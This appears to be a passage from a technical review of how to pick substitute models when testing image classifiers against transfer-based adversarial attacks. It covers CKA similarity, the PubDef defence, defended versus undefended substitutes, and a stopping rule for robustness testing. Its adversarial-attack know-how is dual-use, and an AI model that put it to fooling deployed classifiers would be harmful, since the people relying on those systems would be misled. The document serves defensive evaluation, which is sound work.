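The thresholds come from *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025), which compared 20 convolutional ImageNet networks. Similarity scores for the pairs ranged from 0.32 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores follow a normal distribution, only about four of the 190 pairs reach 0.55, and four pairs can include at most eight of the 20 networks. A tester would then find no substitute that counts as similar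 for most targets in this set.

The most similar pair was SqueezeNet and MNASNet, two small networks from different families. The network score appears to average over all pairs of layers, including early layers paired with late ones, which would hide similarities within a family. When Klause and Bunzel compared only layers at similar depths, the scores spread out, ranging from 0.40 to 0.75, and the VGG, ResNet and RegNet families stood out. Cox and Bunzel suggest thresholds of 0.7 and 0.45 for this version of the score.

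The earlier study offers much weaker evidence for using CKA to estimate the success of black-box attacks than Cox and Bunzel report. They write that it demonstrated CKA's effectiveness. In the study, four kinds of correlation coefficient showed a possible link between similarity and transfer for AlexNet, the VGGs and the DenseNets, but none for the ResNets and RegNets. No attack had a consistent correlation across all the networks.

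A decision tree did predict transfer accurately for attacks that query a model and for Carlini and Wagner attacks, which search for the smallest sufficient change. But these attacks' success rates averaged 92% to 94%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so guessing the average every time would have been nearly as accurate. The tree also received the number of layers in each network, which largely identifies the network, so it could have learned which targets were easy to fool without using CKA. It was less accurate for the other attacks, whose transfer varied more.

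The success rates are also hard to believe. Ten of the 14 attacks succeeded on other networks more than 87% of the time, which was the average success rate on the networks the attacks were made on. A standard iterative attack transferred 75% of the time when it aimed at a chosen label and only 46% when any wrong label counted as a success. This pattern would make sense if the figures gave the share of images that the target still classified correctly, but Klause and Bunzel present them as success rates. Until someone repeats the experiment, CKA has little support as a guide to choosing substitutes.

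### Four substitutes against 264 attacks

*PubDef*, the 2023 defence by Sitawarin and colleagues, gives better evidence of how few substitutes might be enough. It assumes that attackers use public models and don't train their own or send many queries. The defender uses a few public models to make adversarial examples, then trains the target to classify them correctly.

Sitawarin and colleagues sorted public models into four groups by training method: ordinary training, adversarial training under an $L_\infty$ budget, adversarial training under an $L_2$ budget, and training to withstand image corruptions. For CIFAR-10, they used one substitute from each group. For ImageNet and CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes), they used three substitutes because public $L_2$ models were scarce. They then tested the finished model against 264 attacks, one for each pairing of 24 public models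 and 11 algorithms. The table gives accuracy, and the last three rows are for the strongest attack in each case.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model, unaltered images | 96.3% | 81.5% | 80.4% |
| PubDef, unaltered images | 96.1% | 76.2% | 78.6% |
| Best adversarially trained model, all 264 attacks | 68.8% | 32.8% | 36.2% |
| PubDef, only the attacks used in training | 90.3% | 52.6% | 70.6% |
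| PubDef, all 264 attacks | 88.6% | 50.8% | 63.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the 260 attacks that the defence had not trained on lowered accuracy by only another 1.7 points. Training on 8, 12 or all 24 public models raised accuracy under attack by about one point and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about the same amount.

The choice of the four mattered far more. Accuracy under attack fell to 83.4% without the ordinary model, 80.6% without the $L_\infty$ model, 60.1% without the $L_2$ model, and 56.9% without the corruption-trained model. Picking a random model from each group gave 77.3% on average, while picking at random regardless of group gave 62.9%.

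The 264 attacks seem to exploit only a handful of distinct weaknesses on CIFAR-10, and these depend more on how a substitute was trained than on how many substitutes there are. The ImageNet result is less clear-cut, because unfamiliar attacks lowered accuracy by another 7.6 points. The familiar attacks came from three models, so those three did not cover every weakness.

Two details make the results look better than a tester should expect. First, to choose their substitutes, Sitawarin and colleagues checked attacks from every public model and swapped in a more damaging model if it belonged to the same group. They made one swap for CIFAR-100 and one for ImageNet, so the other models for those datasets were not fully held out. Second, the table gives accuracy under the strongest single attack. A tester wants the share of images that the target classifies correctly under all 264 attacks, which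 can't be higher and may be much lower, since different attacks can fool the target on different images.

No one seems to have independently re-tested PubDef. *MAPE* (2026) describes a later defence that also trains on perturbations from several sources, but its test on unfamiliar target models compares that defence with HGD and LDT, not PubDef.

### Matching the target's defence

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) also found that training method matters. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, they used 18 models as substitutes and another 163 as targets. They ran nine untargeted attacks, with a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. The table, from the version they presented at the AAMAS conference in 2026, shows the average increase in the target's error rate, in percentage points.

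| Target | Undefended substitutes | Defended substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.4 | 19.3 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.5 | 8.1 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 33.3 | 7.1 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.7 | 4.0 |

Attacks did better on average when the substitute and target were both defended or both undefended, even though the defended models used different defences. Those averages include some weak attacks, but the best attacks also differed. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack from undefended substitutes added 4.6 points to the error rate, and the best from a defended substitute added 17.2. A tester who used only undefended substitutes would have found about a quarter of the increase that a defended substitute produced.

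The robustness of the defended substitute seemed to matter less. Fenaux and colleagues tested ten defended substitutes, from the least to the most robust, and found correlations between robustness and transfer ranging from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. With only ten models, a moderate correlation can easily be due to chance, so this is weak evidence that robustness makes no difference.

Attacks transfer poorly between a defended and an undefended model, even when both have the same architecture. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), seven attacks made on an undefended ResNet-50 fooled a defended ResNet-50 at most 2.2% of the time. When the attacks were made on the defended model and tested on the undefended one, the highest rate was 6.4%. A tester should therefore include both defended and undefended models before adding more architectures of either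 kind.

### Choosing the least similar models

Within a pool of candidates, a tester can use the greedy method described earlier, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, developed for object detectors. If $E$ is the set chosen so far and $s(a,b)$ the average cosine between the gradients of models $a$ and $b$, the next choice is

$$\arg\min_{a \notin E}\; \max_{b \in E}\; s(a,b)$$

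Suppose models A and B are already in the set. Candidate C has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with A and 0.02 with B, and candidate D has 0.15 with both. The method picks D because its highest similarity to a model in the set is 0.15, while C's is 0.30. Liu, Wang and colleagues chose four detectors from their pool: YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet.

They warn that very dissimilar models have conflicting gradients, which makes it hard to find one perturbation that fools them all. When they gave an older ensemble attack a more varied set of detectors, it transferred worse than an attack built on a single model. This is a problem for attackers, who want a perturbation that works on every model. A tester can run a separate attack from each substitute model and combine the failures they find, so conflicting gradients do no harm.

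The greedy method has another weakness that does affect testers. It would pick an untrained network early because the network's gradients are unrelated to those of any other model, but such a network would reveal almost nothing. The pool should therefore contain only models that perform the task well. A low cosine also doesn't prove that a model will reveal new failures, since models with nearly perpendicular gradients can share many failures.

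### A rule for when to stop

Instead of fixing the number beforehand, a tester can keep adding substitutes until new ones reveal few new failures:

1. Fix the test images, the attacks and the perturbation budget. Group the available models by training method and architecture, and hold some back, including at least one whole group.
2. Attack the target from one of the remaining models and record which images it misclassifies. Add other models one at a time, starting with the least similar.
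3. After each addition, count the images on which attacks from the held-out models fool the target but attacks from the substitutes used so far do not.
4. Stop when this count stays below a chosen limit, such as 1% of the test images, for several additions in a row.

The tester needs to run the held-out attacks only once, because only the comparison changes. Holding back a whole group of models matters because a random selection will mostly resemble the ones in use. For example, half of the 24 public models in the PubDef tests were ordinary ones.

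If the substitutes are a random sample, their own results also provide an estimate. Let $Q_1$ be the number of images on which exactly one of the $T$ substitutes led to a failure. Any of the substitutes could have come last, and the last one added only the failures that no other had revealed. On average, it therefore added

$$\frac{Q_1}{T}$$

new failures, and the next random substitute should add no more than that. With eight substitutes and 40 such images, the tester can expect at most about five new failures from a ninth. This estimate doesn't apply to models chosen for their dissimilarity.

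Confirming that the search is complete can take more models than the search itself. Suppose the held-out models are a random sample of the models attackers use, and none reveals more new failures than the limit allows. By the formula used earlier for five substitutes, with ten held-out models, up to 26% of attackers' models could still exceed the limit. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 held-out models.

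### What the rule cannot guarantee

The rule can stop too early if the pool lacks an important kind of model. A tester with a defended CIFAR-10 classifier and only undefended substitutes would see few failures from the start, and the count of new ones would soon level off. The tester would miss the attacks that add 17 points to the error rate. Private models trained on unusual data could have the same effect, and no test on public models can rule it out.

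Attackers may also use a better algorithm, a larger budget, several substitutes together or queries to the target. Testers can include these, but only the versions they know about. In the PubDef tests, the best attack that combined four substitutes left accuracy at 91.7%, doing less damage than the best attack from a single model. However, Sitawarin and colleagues tried only simple ensembles, and stronger ones might do more damage.

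A low count of new failures also doesn't mean that the target has few weaknesses, because the rule counts an image once no matter how many perturbations of it would succeed. PubDef's accuracy fell to 0% when the attacker could use the defended model's own gradients, so almost every image still had adversarial perturbations that attacks built on the substitutes had not found.

The result applies only to the version of the model that the tester measured. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2026) attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with an ensemble of ten substitutes. A ResNet-18 trained with a learning rate of 0.1 classified none of the adversarial examples correctly. The same architecture trained with a learning rate of 0.0001 classified 48% of them correctly, although its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95% to 83%. A developer who retrains a model therefore has to repeat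 the test, even if the architecture and data stay the same.
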